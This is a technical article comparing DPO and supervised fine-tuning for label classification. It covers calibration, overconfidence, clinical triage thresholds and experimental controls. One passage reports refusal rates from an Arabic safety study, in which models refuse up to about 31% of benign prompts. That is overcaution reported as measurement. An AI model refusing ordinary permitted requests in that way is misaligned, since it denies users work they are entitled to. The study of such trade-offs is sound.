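DPO can also compare several answers at once. Asadi and colleagues show that the version for ranked lists is again ordinary classification, with a choice among the whole list instead of between two answers. A labelled example identifies only the top-ranked answer, so only the choice of that answer applies. If β is 1 and the reference model gives every label the same probability, comparing the correct label with all the wrong ones gives the SFT loss over the label list.

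Unlike DPO, SFT also directly lowers the probability of text outside the label list. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model gives 0.3 to the chosen answer, 0.2 to the rejected one and 0.5 to the third. If training moves these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the DPO loss is zero, although the chosen answer has become less likely. The SFT loss would be 1.61, and it reaches zero only when the chosen answer has a probability of 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports such falls in the chosen answer's probability in real models, even with one-token answers.

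If the third answer is "I think", a triage model with unrestricted output would usually fail to give a label. This failure wouldn't be visible if the software allowed only "urgent" and "nonurgent", because "urgent" would still be more probable than "nonurgent".

Not penalising other text can help when that text means the same as the correct label. If the training label is "urgent", SFT lowers the probability of "Urgent" as though it were a mistake. Liang and colleagues prove that learning one preferred wording can make their simplified classifier give wrong answers on an earlier task, even when every training answer is correct. However, their proof requires the preference for one wording to be stronger in one class than in the other. Most label lists have one fixed spelling for each label, which makes the preference equally strong in both classes, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

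### Penalising many wrong answers without preference pairs

A developer can push down wrong answers without a separate preference stage. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) start with image classifiers, which don't need a second stage to learn that "dog" is better than "cat" for a picture of a dog, because the standard loss already compares the score for "dog" with the score for every other category. They argue that SFT lacks this comparison between whole answers, since it trains one token at a time. Their example is a pair of sentences that name either 9.9 or 9.11 as the larger number and differ only in the last token. SFT can make the right ending more likely and still leave the wrong one likely. By the gradient above, SFT does push the wrong ending down, so whether it stays likely would depend on how far training has gone.

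Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), gives every possible output y a score s(y) and minimises

DFT loss = −s(correct) + τ × log [sum of exp(s(y) / τ) over all outputs y]

where τ is a positive setting called the temperature. The first term rewards a high score for the correct answer, and the second penalises high scores for all outputs, including wrong ones. Outputs with higher scores contribute more to the sum, so the likeliest wrong answers get the strongest push. A loss that averages over separate preference pairs lacks this property, because the push on each wrong answer depends only on its own gap from the correct one.

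In the main version of DFT, the score is the log-probability of the whole output, so the first term is the SFT loss. At a temperature of 1, the second term is the logarithm of the sum of all output probabilities. That sum is 1, so the penalty is zero and DFT reduces exactly to SFT. In both experiments, the best temperature for this version was 1.0.

DFT nevertheless differs from SFT in practice because no computer can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. Guo and colleagues estimated the sum from a few outputs that the original model had written for each prompt, some of them after the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant." Training on this estimate lowers the probability of the sampled outputs. At a temperature of 1, the exact loss is the same as for SFT, so any benefit must come from how the samples are chosen and how the sum is estimated. The team normally smoothed the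 estimate with a running average. Without it, the mean score on seven benchmarks fell from 62.8 to 52.5, well below SFT. DFT2, a version that needs fewer computing resources, scores each output by its average log-probability per token, so its penalty doesn't vanish in the same way.

For the comparison on seven benchmarks, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 61,000 prompts paired with good answers. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, truthfulness and following instructions.

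| Training | Source of rejected or penalised answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 61.8 |
| DFT | Original model | 62.8 |
| DFT2 | Original model | 62.6 |
| DPO loss, without SFT first | Original model | 57.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | Original model | 58.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | Preference dataset | 63.0 |

DFT improved on SFT by about one point and nearly matched SFT followed by DPO on real preference data. When DPO used the original model's own outputs as rejected answers, it did worse overall than SFT alone. Applied after SFT, it raised the truthfulness score from 50 to 62 but cut the instruction-following score from 50 to 26 and the arithmetic score from 45 to 31. In a separate mathematics experiment, DFT scored 79.2% on school-level problems and 28.3% on competition problems, while SFT scored 77.7% and 28.2%. Training took 9.2 hours for DFT and 7.3 hours for either DFT2 or SFT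 followed by DPO. The DFT methods needed another 1.3 hours to generate the penalised answers.

These tests measure general language ability, and the gains over SFT are modest. DFT is also much less necessary for a short label list, because software can add up the scores of four news topics exactly, and a classification head trained with SFT already does so. DFT is more useful for long answers, where an exact sum is impossible.

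### What a flipped label can add

With two labels, a flipped-label pair adds no information to the SFT example. Once the physician has marked a message "urgent", a program can fill in "nonurgent" as the rejected answer without reading the message. Drawing a wrong label at random from a longer list adds no information about the message either.

DPO could still learn a better rule from the same information, but the reason would have to lie in the training process. The cause might be optimisation, such as the weight on solved examples, the learning rate or the number of steps, or it might be regularisation, meaning anything that discourages the model from fitting the training data too closely. DPO's reference model is meant to regularise training in this way. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives SFT and DPO from one objective and finds a basic difference between them, which is that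 SFT loses the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lowering the learning rate for SFT, so that the model moves less, significantly improved instruction following. A fair comparison with DPO should therefore include an SFT run with a lower learning rate.

The reference model also slows the drift in DPO but never stops it, because with a target of 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rejected one, the loss keeps falling as the label gap grows. Asadi and colleagues describe a variant with softer targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1. With those targets, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(9) / β, or about 22 when β is 0.1, and rises beyond that. Ordinary classifiers use softened targets for the same purpose, so this restraint doesn't require preference pairs either.

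In Savage and colleagues' clinical triage pairs, the rejected answer was just the other label. Supervised tuning already lowers that label's probability, so seeing wrong answers is unlikely by itself to explain DPO's gain. Their exam-question pairs did contain new information, because the correct answer alone doesn't reveal which mistakes are plausible.

From their work on computer code, Yin and colleagues predict that SFT will be enough when the training data contains a verifiably correct answer, and that DPO will help when there may be better answers than the known ones. They trained six models and gave each one five attempts at 500 programming problems. When they trained for correctness, adding DPO after SFT lowered the share of problems solved for five models, by up to 2.4 percentage points, and left the sixth unchanged. When they trained for efficiency and counted solutions that were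 both correct and faster than a baseline, adding DPO helped four of the six models, but by no more than 0.4 points, or two problems. These results support the first half of the prediction better than the second. Assigning a label resembles the correctness task because no answer is better than the right label, but programs are much longer than labels and so give DPO more ways to go wrong.

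## Accuracy and confidence when both methods train on the same labels

If a flipped label adds no information, DPO and SFT should reach similar accuracy when they train on the same labels. Xie and colleagues at Amazon ran this comparison on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with SFT, another with DPO, and a third with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

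Four of their tasks involve classification. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, AG News has stories to sort into four topics, CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five possible answers each, and HellaSwag has passages with four possible endings each. For the other two tasks, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), the model wrote its own answers. It answered the TriviaQA questions once from memory and once with retrieved documents, making seven tests in all.

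All three copies trained for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples. SFT used 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. DPO used 16 pairs per step, half that learning rate and a β of 0.05. Both methods therefore processed 32 answers per step, but SFT processed twice as many prompts. Over the whole run, SFT made about one and a half passes through the data. DPO made about three quarters of one pass, so it probably never trained on a quarter of the prompts.

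| Accuracy | Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.40% | 89.33% | 89.17% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.21% | 83.54% | 81.82% |
| AG News | 85.63% | 90.42% | 89.53% |
| HellaSwag | 79.64% | 91.34% | 89.35% |

SFT did better than DPO on all four tasks, by 1.2 points on average. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If the team used the standard test sets, the BoolQ gap is about 5 questions out of 3,270 and the CommonsenseQA gap is 21 out of 1,221. The HellaSwag gap is about 200 questions out of 10,042, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But DPO had fewer prompts and a lower learning rate, so a longer DPO run might have closed that gap.

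The rejected labels, which the team drew at random, gave DPO no visible advantage here. DPO did much better in the clinical triage experiment, but there it was applied after SFT. Both experiments used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so neither measures transfer.

The three open-ended tests provide less evidence about the effect of penalising rejected answers, because the rejected answer was an empty string, which contains no plausible mistake to learn from. SFT and DPO finished within one point of each other on all three.

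### Confidence on the same tests

SFT and DPO differed far more in confidence than in accuracy. For classification, Xie and colleagues used the normalised confidence of the chosen label. For the open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the normalised confidence of "Yes". They also trained all three copies on such questions, with the opposite reply as DPO's rejected answer.

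The table gives averages over the seven tests. A lower ECE means better calibration, and a higher AUROC means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

| | Starting model | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.785 | 0.809 |

DPO has a lower calibration error than the starting model because it makes fewer mistakes, which is also how Xie and colleagues explain it. Its confidence did not become more realistic. On BoolQ, the DPO model was wrong 10.8% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105. The two numbers nearly match because the model was close to 100% confident on almost every question. The same pattern appears on the other classification tasks and in the starting model.

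The contrast is clearer in the ten confidence groups used to calculate ECE. On all four classification tasks, the DPO model's average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups. These include the second-lowest BoolQ group, where the model was right only 76% of the time. In the SFT model's second-lowest BoolQ group, average confidence was 0.755 and the model was right 75% of the time.

The starting model was already overconfident because its developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that SFT corrected the overconfidence and DPO did not, but it doesn't show that DPO makes a well-calibrated model overconfident. Nearly all of the fall in AUROC comes from the mathematics problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Averaged over the four classification tasks, AUROC stayed at about 0.79 with DPO and rose to 0.86 with SFT.

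### Why the best DPO solution is overconfident

The DPO loss itself gives a reason to expect overconfidence. Suppose that many physicians read the same message, and a fraction q of them would label it "urgent" while the rest would choose "nonurgent". Each physician's label becomes one training example. If only those two labels are possible and p is the model's probability for "urgent", the average SFT loss is

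average SFT loss = −q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. If 80% of physicians choose "urgent", the best SFT model gives that label a probability of 0.8.

For DPO, the chosen label is "urgent" in a fraction q of the pairs and "nonurgent" in the others. Let Δ and m be the label gap and margin for "urgent" over "nonurgent". Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the margin, so

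average DPO loss = −q × log σ(βm) − (1 − q) × log σ(−βm)

The derivative with respect to m is β × (σ(βm) − q). Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lists the same expression for a version of DPO that allows for a share of reversed labels. It is zero when σ(βm) = q. The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, log(q / (1 − q)), so the best label gap is

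Δ(best) = Δ(reference) + logit(q) / β

With q at 0.8, the logit is 1.39. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both labels equal probability, the best label gap is 13.9, and the model gives "urgent" a probability of more than 0.999999. The physicians favour "urgent" by 4 to 1, and DPO raises those odds to the power 1/β, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

| Share of physicians choosing "urgent" | Best SFT probability | Best DPO probability, β = 0.5 | Best DPO probability, β = 0.1 |
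|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999999 |

Most datasets have only one label per text, but the same reasoning applies to texts that the model can't tell apart. Suppose there are a hundred such messages, of which 80 are urgent. The best SFT model gives the label "urgent" a probability of 0.8 for every message, while the best DPO model gives it more than 0.999999, even for the 20 that aren't urgent.

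Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a general reason to expect the SFT loss to produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence on that group would reduce the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when the answers were a word or a sentence long. The chat versions were not reliably calibrated.

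Under DPO, lowering the model's confidence from 70% would increase the loss. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both labels equal probability, the loss for a group with 60% accuracy is lowest at 98% confidence, so training would raise the model's confidence.

The formula also shows why DPO doesn't correct an overconfident starting model. Suppose the reference model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.999 when only 80% of physicians agree. SFT would bring this down towards 0.8. DPO adds logit(q) / β to the reference model's log-odds, which raises them from 6.9 to 20.8 when β = 0.1. Running SFT first doesn't avoid the problem. Even if the reference model is calibrated at 0.8, the odds at DPO's optimum are 4¹¹ to 1, or about four million to one.

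A biased reference model can make the best DPO solution favour the wrong label. If 60% of physicians choose "urgent" but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, the best label gap with β at 0.1 is −2.9, which still favours "nonurgent". The best SFT solution depends only on the labels, not on the starting model.

Real training may not reach these optimal solutions for each loss. Kruzhilov trained the same Qwen model on human preferences between chat answers and found that a very small β leaves it almost unchanged, because β also scales the size of each update. The model drifted furthest from the reference with β at 0.002, less at 0.01, and hardly at all at the smallest values. This turning point is far below the 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used. Kruzhilov also used plain gradient descent, and more common optimisers partly hide the effect. Still, the formula explains the direction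 of the overconfidence in Xie and colleagues' experiment better than its exact size.

### Recovering the probability

At DPO's best solution, σ(βm) equals the fraction q, so a developer can recover q from the label gaps of the trained and reference models. In the example with 80% agreement, β × m is 0.1 × 13.9, or 1.39, and the sigmoid of 1.39 is 0.8. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same relationship to derive the loss, where σ(βm) is the modelled chance that a person prefers one answer to the other.

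This recovery follows from the mathematics, but Xie and colleagues did not test it. They measured the model's ordinary label probabilities. To use σ(βm) instead, a developer has to run both the trained model and the reference model on every message. If the reference gap is always zero, the trained model is enough, and the method amounts to multiplying its label gap by β.

Using σ(βm) as the confidence works only if training gets close to the best solution. Suppose q is 0.8, β is 0.05 and the reference gap is zero. The best margin m is then 27.7. If training stops when m is 10, σ(βm) is only 0.62, which is too low, and the ordinary probability is 0.99995, which is far too high. It is safer to choose the divisor for the margin by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled messages that the model hasn't seen.

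Memorisation is a bigger obstacle. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that if one answer is always preferred in the data, the best DPO solution gives the other zero probability, whatever the value of β. A true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are few labels. Three physicians who each choose "urgent" with a probability of 0.8 will all choose it about half the time. With a single label per message, the labels for each message are always unanimous, so σ(βm) also approaches 1 for a model that memorises individual messages.

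They propose a loss called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. In the form Kruzhilov gives, the target margin is 1 / (2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. With an even reference model and unanimous labels, that corresponds to a probability of 0.993. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which is equivalent to adding a penalty for overconfidence to DPO when the preference signal is weak. This requires information about how strong each preference is, which a single label doesn't provide.

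### When SFT is badly calibrated too

SFT can also give unreliable confidence by memorising single labels and pushing their probabilities towards 1. The SFT model in the Amazon experiment made only about one and a half passes through its data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change considerably after one extra pass, and that it differs between training sets of 100 and 2,000 examples. A developer who chooses the stopping point by accuracy alone may therefore get unreliable confidence from either method.

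Two recent reviews are also less favourable to SFT. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists it alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause of poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. These findings mostly concern broad training for chat assistants, where the training answers may look little like the test questions. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of questions, so their result supports SFT for calibration when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A clinic that starts receiving a new kind of message would need to check calibration again.

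By contrast, *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average ECE for DPO (0.101) than for SFT (0.112). Its tasks included mathematics, summaries and dialogue, and its confidence scores came from separate systems that checked or judged the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the label probabilities that a triage threshold would use.

### Thresholds, abstention and referral to people

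Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low, leaving the case to a person instead of giving a label. Suppose a clinic sends a message to a nurse whenever the model's confidence is below 90%. With a calibrated SFT model, messages with a 60% chance of being urgent go to the nurse. With the best DPO solution, when β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both labels equal probability, the model labels those messages urgent with 98% confidence and the nurse doesn't see them. The nurse sees only messages where the more likely label has less than about a 55% chance of being right.

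The clinic would have to raise its threshold to about 0.9999999997 to refer the same messages as before. Software that rounds probabilities can't apply such a threshold reliably. A threshold on the label gap is more practical, since it would be about 22. The clinic would still need labelled messages to check the setting, because real training may stop short of the best solution.

Xie and colleagues tested a system on TriviaQA that looked up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31% with the starting model, and from 2% to 84% with the SFT model. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT system looked up 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 points of accuracy, compared with 19.75 points from looking up every question.

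They did not run the DPO model in this system, but its confidence on the same questions suggests that it would respond poorly too. Average confidence was close to zero in the four lowest groups and close to 1 in the five highest. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would trigger a lookup for roughly 40% to 50% of questions.

A clinic with a fixed number of nurses might not need calibrated probabilities. Each day it could refer to nurses the fifth of messages the model is least confident about, which requires only that the model tend to be less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. The BoolQ results suggest that DPO would do well here. When the least confident fifth of answers was removed, 95.0% of the remaining answers were correct for SFT and 94.7% for DPO.

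DPO did worse when people could check more cases. The next table shows each model's error rate on the half of cases where it was most confident, calculated from the group averages in the same experiment.

| Errors in the most confident half | Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.1% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.7% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| AG News | 6.5% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| HellaSwag | 5.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

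If people checked the less confident half of each model's answers, the DPO model's unchecked answers would contain two to four times as many errors as the SFT model's. On BoolQ, they would also contain more errors than the starting model's, even though the DPO model's overall accuracy was almost five points higher.

Part of this difference may come from how the team read the probabilities. For the questions about the model's own answers, their software retrieved only the 20 most likely tokens and treated any label outside that list as having zero probability. If they read the classification labels in the same way, every answer whose alternatives were not on the list would have a confidence of exactly 1, and confidence could not rank those answers against each other. The DPO results on BoolQ fit this slightly, since accuracy moves between 92% and 96% across the eight most confident groups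 without rising steadily. Using the models' raw label scores might recover some of the ranking.

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. A developer could try the same after DPO, although SFT usually comes first and Xie and colleagues did not test the reverse order.

### A related trade-off in refusals

A chat assistant that has to refuse harmful requests makes a similar decision to a triage model. It can err by missing harmful requests or by refusing benign ones. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured both errors on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign Arabic prompts.

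They first trained each model with SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then ran DPO with β at 0.1. For harmful prompts, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was a harmful reply. For benign prompts, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, SFT | Harmful prompts refused, then DPO | Benign prompts refused, SFT | Benign prompts refused, then DPO |
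|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Llama 8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

DPO mostly changed how readily the models refused. Three models refused fewer harmful and benign prompts after DPO, and Llama refused more of each, so no model improved on both measures. The bell-curve method from the triage results gives a rough estimate of how well the models separated harmful prompts from benign ones. The distance between the two stayed at about 2.3 standard deviations for Qwen 7B and 2.2 or 2.3 for Llama. It fell from 2.2 to 2.0 for Qwen 3B and from 2.4 to 2.2 for ALLaM.

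SFT alone could change Llama in much the same way. When Zbib and colleagues raised the share of refusals in its SFT data from 5% to 10%, one version refused 95.3% of harmful prompts and 31.2% of benign ones, close to its results after DPO.

The comparison with label classifiers is limited because the models wrote full replies and the study did not measure confidence. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the final human verdict on 88.7% of 300 sampled replies, so small differences are uncertain. A reply that isn't a refusal can also be safe or merely confused. If DPO has made a triage system too ready to choose "urgent", a developer can adjust its threshold after training. An ordinary chat assistant has no such threshold, so changing the balance usually means changing the training or adding a separate filter.

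## Whether the gain comes from the rejected answer or from extra training

When accuracy rises after a developer adds DPO to a model already trained with SFT, the rejected answers may not be the reason. The model has also taken more training steps and made more passes through the labelled examples, and the developer has had a second set of settings to tune. Any of these can raise accuracy without rejected answers. The clinical triage experiment has this problem because Savage and colleagues ran DPO on top of SFT and tried twelve combinations of settings for DPO but only four for SFT.

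Suppose a triage model labels 80% of messages correctly after SFT and 86% after a further round of DPO. If the same model would have reached 85% with more SFT, the rejected labels can account for at most one of the six points. If more SFT would have made the model overfit and drop to 78%, DPO's advantage over more SFT is eight points.

More training, even on new posts, doesn't guarantee a gain. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on 3,156 Indian social media posts, each labelled derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They then ran DPO on 790 further labelled posts. Macro-F1 fell from 69.5 to 68.4 on 987 test posts. They conclude that DPO offers no benefit over SFT for classification, but they didn't run SFT on the same 790 posts, so the posts themselves could have caused the drop.

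### The control runs

The most useful control is continued SFT, in which one copy of the SFT model gets more SFT on the same examples that another copy sees in DPO. The developer has to decide whether to give both copies equal steps or equal computing time. On the urinary infection task, 1,000 steps of DPO took as long as about 2,500 steps of SFT, so matching computing time would give the control about two and a half times as many steps.

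Another control is to run each method alone from the same starting model. When Xie and colleagues did this, SFT did slightly better than DPO on labels. The gap can be far larger when the model has to write a long answer. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to turn descriptions of multi-stage decision problems into mathematical form. The model solved 9.1% of the problems before training, 18.9% after DPO alone, 34.1% after SFT alone and 40.2% after both.

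The amount of SFT before DPO matters too. *From SFT to RL* (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in computer code. DPO did worse than ORPO, another preference method, after one pass of SFT, but did better after more SFT. A study that tests only one stopping point for SFT can therefore be misleading about what DPO adds. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran DPO and related methods with SFT, without it, and on a model already tuned to follow instructions.

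A fair comparison also needs equal tuning effort for each method. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) does this by testing six combinations of settings for each: three learning rates and two values of β for DPO, and three learning rates and one or two passes for SFT. Searching the same range can still be unfair if that range suits only one of the options being compared. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares sources of preference data and initially used the same learning rates for all of them. A rate of 10⁻⁶ often badly damaged models trained on one source. Those models did best at 10⁻⁷, so the team extended the search to lower rates.

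Few studies include continued SFT, but including it can change the conclusion. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write programs for a logic solver and use the results to answer questions. They tested it on 1,000 hard problems, with four attempts at each, and gave continued SFT as much computation as DPO.

| | SFT | Continued SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
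| Attempts correct | 58.5% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Problems with all four attempts correct | 40.9% | 44.0% | 43.9% |
| Problems with at least one correct | 71.5% | 70.0% | 71.8% |

The share of problems with four correct attempts, a sign of consistency, rose by three points with both DPO and continued SFT (the middle column), so extra training alone could explain that rise. Continued SFT produced only a third of DPO's gain in correct attempts. The rest of that gain, about one point, might come from the rejected answers.

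In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) used a different control. They trained a model to believe a supplied passage even when it contradicts what the model has memorised. SFT on examples with such conflicts raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 55.8% to 62.0%. SFT on ordinary examples without conflicts raised it to 58.3%, so about 40% of the gain did not depend on training on conflicts. DPO reached 64.6%, but it used different data and processed 13,500 pairs over the whole run, compared with 3,000 examples for SFT. They therefore present their results as a comparison of whole training recipes, not of loss functions.

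### Paraphrase detection with a small model

Feng and Yang come closest to a full set of controls on a classification task. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 283,011 question pairs from Quora and measured accuracy on 40,430 held-out pairs. The table gives each run's best result and the number of passes through the training data that produced it.

| Training | SFT passes | DPO passes | Accuracy |
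|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 9 | 0 | 89.87% |
| DPO alone | 0 | 7 | 89.46% |
| Short SFT, then DPO | 3 | 9 | 89.77% |
| Long SFT, then DPO | 9 | 5 | 90.05% |

The first and third rows amount to a continued-SFT control. Both models had three passes of SFT, then one got six more passes of SFT and the other got nine of DPO. The SFT-only model finished 0.10 points ahead. In a separate comparison, SFT had reached 89.24% after three passes, so stopping SFT there would have made DPO appear to add about half a point, a gain that more SFT would have matched.

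The best result came from DPO after nine passes of SFT, which beat SFT alone by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs. A tenth pass of SFT brought no improvement, which is weak evidence that more SFT would not have helped. But DPO used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the SFT runs with published settings used rates two or ten times as high. Lowering the learning rate late in training often improves accuracy by itself, and Feng and Yang did not try SFT at the lower rate.

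The gain is also smaller than the variation between their runs. In their search for good DPO settings, a run from the same nine-pass SFT model with the same learning rate and β reached 89.75%, below SFT alone, though the search runs may have been shorter. They also chose the settings and the best pass using the same question pairs on which they report accuracy, which tends to favour the method with more settings to choose from. They ran each strategy once and don't treat the differences as statistically significant.

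A stronger reason to doubt that the rejected label produced the gain is that the DPO stage is the same as more SFT with both scores multiplied by β, which was 0.2. This is because the classifier has only two outputs and the DPO loss has no reference model. Any benefit must therefore come from the rescaling, the learning rate, the extra training passes or chance.

DPO helped more when Feng and Yang used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 87.70% to 88.48%. The two losses differ only in scale here too, so this gain can't come from the rejected label either. Accuracy was still well below the 89.87% that SFT reached by training all the weights.

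### Hateful words in context

*Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to teach models to judge whether a word is hateful in a particular sentence. The data consisted of about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, each judged by three people. The chosen answer stated the majority's judgement, and the rejected answer stated the opposite.

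The experiments started from two versions of Llama 3 8B. One was trained with SFT on a broad mixture of instructions, and the other also had preference training for chat. In a harder version of the task, the model had to predict whether all, most, few or none of the annotators would call the word hateful.

| Macro-F1 | General SFT model | The same, after DPO | Preference-tuned model | The same, after DPO |
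|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.640 | 0.689 |
| How many annotators agree | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.308 | 0.311 |

DPO made almost no difference to the general SFT model on the simpler task, but it clearly helped the preference-tuned one. Most of that gain came from hateful uses, for which F1 rose from 0.517 to 0.602. Loftus and colleagues suggest that earlier training had given this model a tendency to avoid the hateful label, and DPO may simply have weakened that tendency. Even after DPO, it did worse than the general SFT model had done with no training on the task.

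Neither model had any SFT on the labels for this task. "General SFT" refers to earlier training on other instructions, so the experiment compares DPO on about 3,100 labelled sentences with no task training. SFT on the same sentences might have raised the score as much as DPO did, or more. The result shows that a model can learn from flipped-label pairs, but not that the rejected answer in each pair was necessary.

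For predicting agreement, the effect of DPO depended on the prompt's wording. Loftus and colleagues tried three other prompts on one tenth of the data (about 390 sentences). With the original prompt, DPO lowered the general SFT model's macro-F1 on these sentences by 0.029. DPO lowered the score by 0.009 when the prompt used simpler language, but raised it by 0.055 when words such as "often" and "rarely" replaced "most" and "few". With both changes, DPO raised the score by 0.024.

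Loftus and colleagues also write that they excluded outputs without a valid label, which can make a model that fails to answer difficult cases look better than it is. For the agreement task, comparing their counts of true and predicted labels gives the number of invalid outputs. The general SFT model gave a valid label for all 3,845 sentences, before and after DPO, while the preference-tuned model failed to do so for 54 before DPO and 104 afterwards. The published accuracies for this task match a calculation that counts these failures as errors, so exclusion probably didn't inflate them. There are no similar counts for the simpler task, where DPO had its largest effect.

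### When DPO becomes SFT

In some conditions, continued SFT and DPO are nearly the same method. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove this for a setting in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model as it trains. Their Theorem 4.5 states that, for small β,

gradient of DPO loss ≈ (β / 2) × gradient of [SFT loss + (β / 2) × KL]

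where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. DPO then amounts to SFT on the chosen answers with a mild penalty for drifting.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient given earlier, in which β × σ(−βm) scales the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' gradients. When βm is close to zero, σ(−βm) is close to 1/2, so every pair gets about the same weight. The next step is to average over the possible rejected answers. Because the model itself generates them, each answer y appears with probability p(y), and the average contribution is

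sum of p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = gradient of [sum of p(y)] = gradient of 1 = 0

The rejected answers cancel out, leaving the SFT gradient multiplied by β / 2. The drift penalty comes from the small difference between σ(−βm) and 1/2.

In the triage message from earlier sections, the correct label is "urgent", and the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "urgent", 0.5 to "nonurgent" and 0.1 to everything else. DPO pushes the chosen token up and the rejected token down by the same amount, and the table counts each push as 1.

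| Sampled rejected answer | Chance | Push on "urgent" | Push on "nonurgent" | Push on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonurgent | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Something else | 0.1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The averages in the last row are the pushes that SFT applies to this message. When the model samples the correct label as the rejected answer, the pair has no effect, so a developer would normally discard it. Without such pairs, the average pushes become 1, −0.83 and −0.17, which are the SFT pushes divided by 0.6. For any one message, training still moves the scores in the same direction as SFT, but messages that the model usually gets right count for more than they do in SFT.

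The approximation is accurate only when βm is small. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 5, the true weight σ(−βm) is 0.378 and the approximation gives 0.375. With a margin of 20, the true weight is 0.12 but the approximation gives zero. The theorem also doesn't cover rejected answers that come from a fixed list or another model.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on chat and reasoning benchmarks, starting from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. The next table shows their results for one of two datasets, which contains 41,633 prompts. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper that paired the same chosen answers with the worst-rated answers available.

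| Benchmark | Starting model | Continued SFT | DPO, freshly sampled rejected answers | DPO, fixed worst-rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
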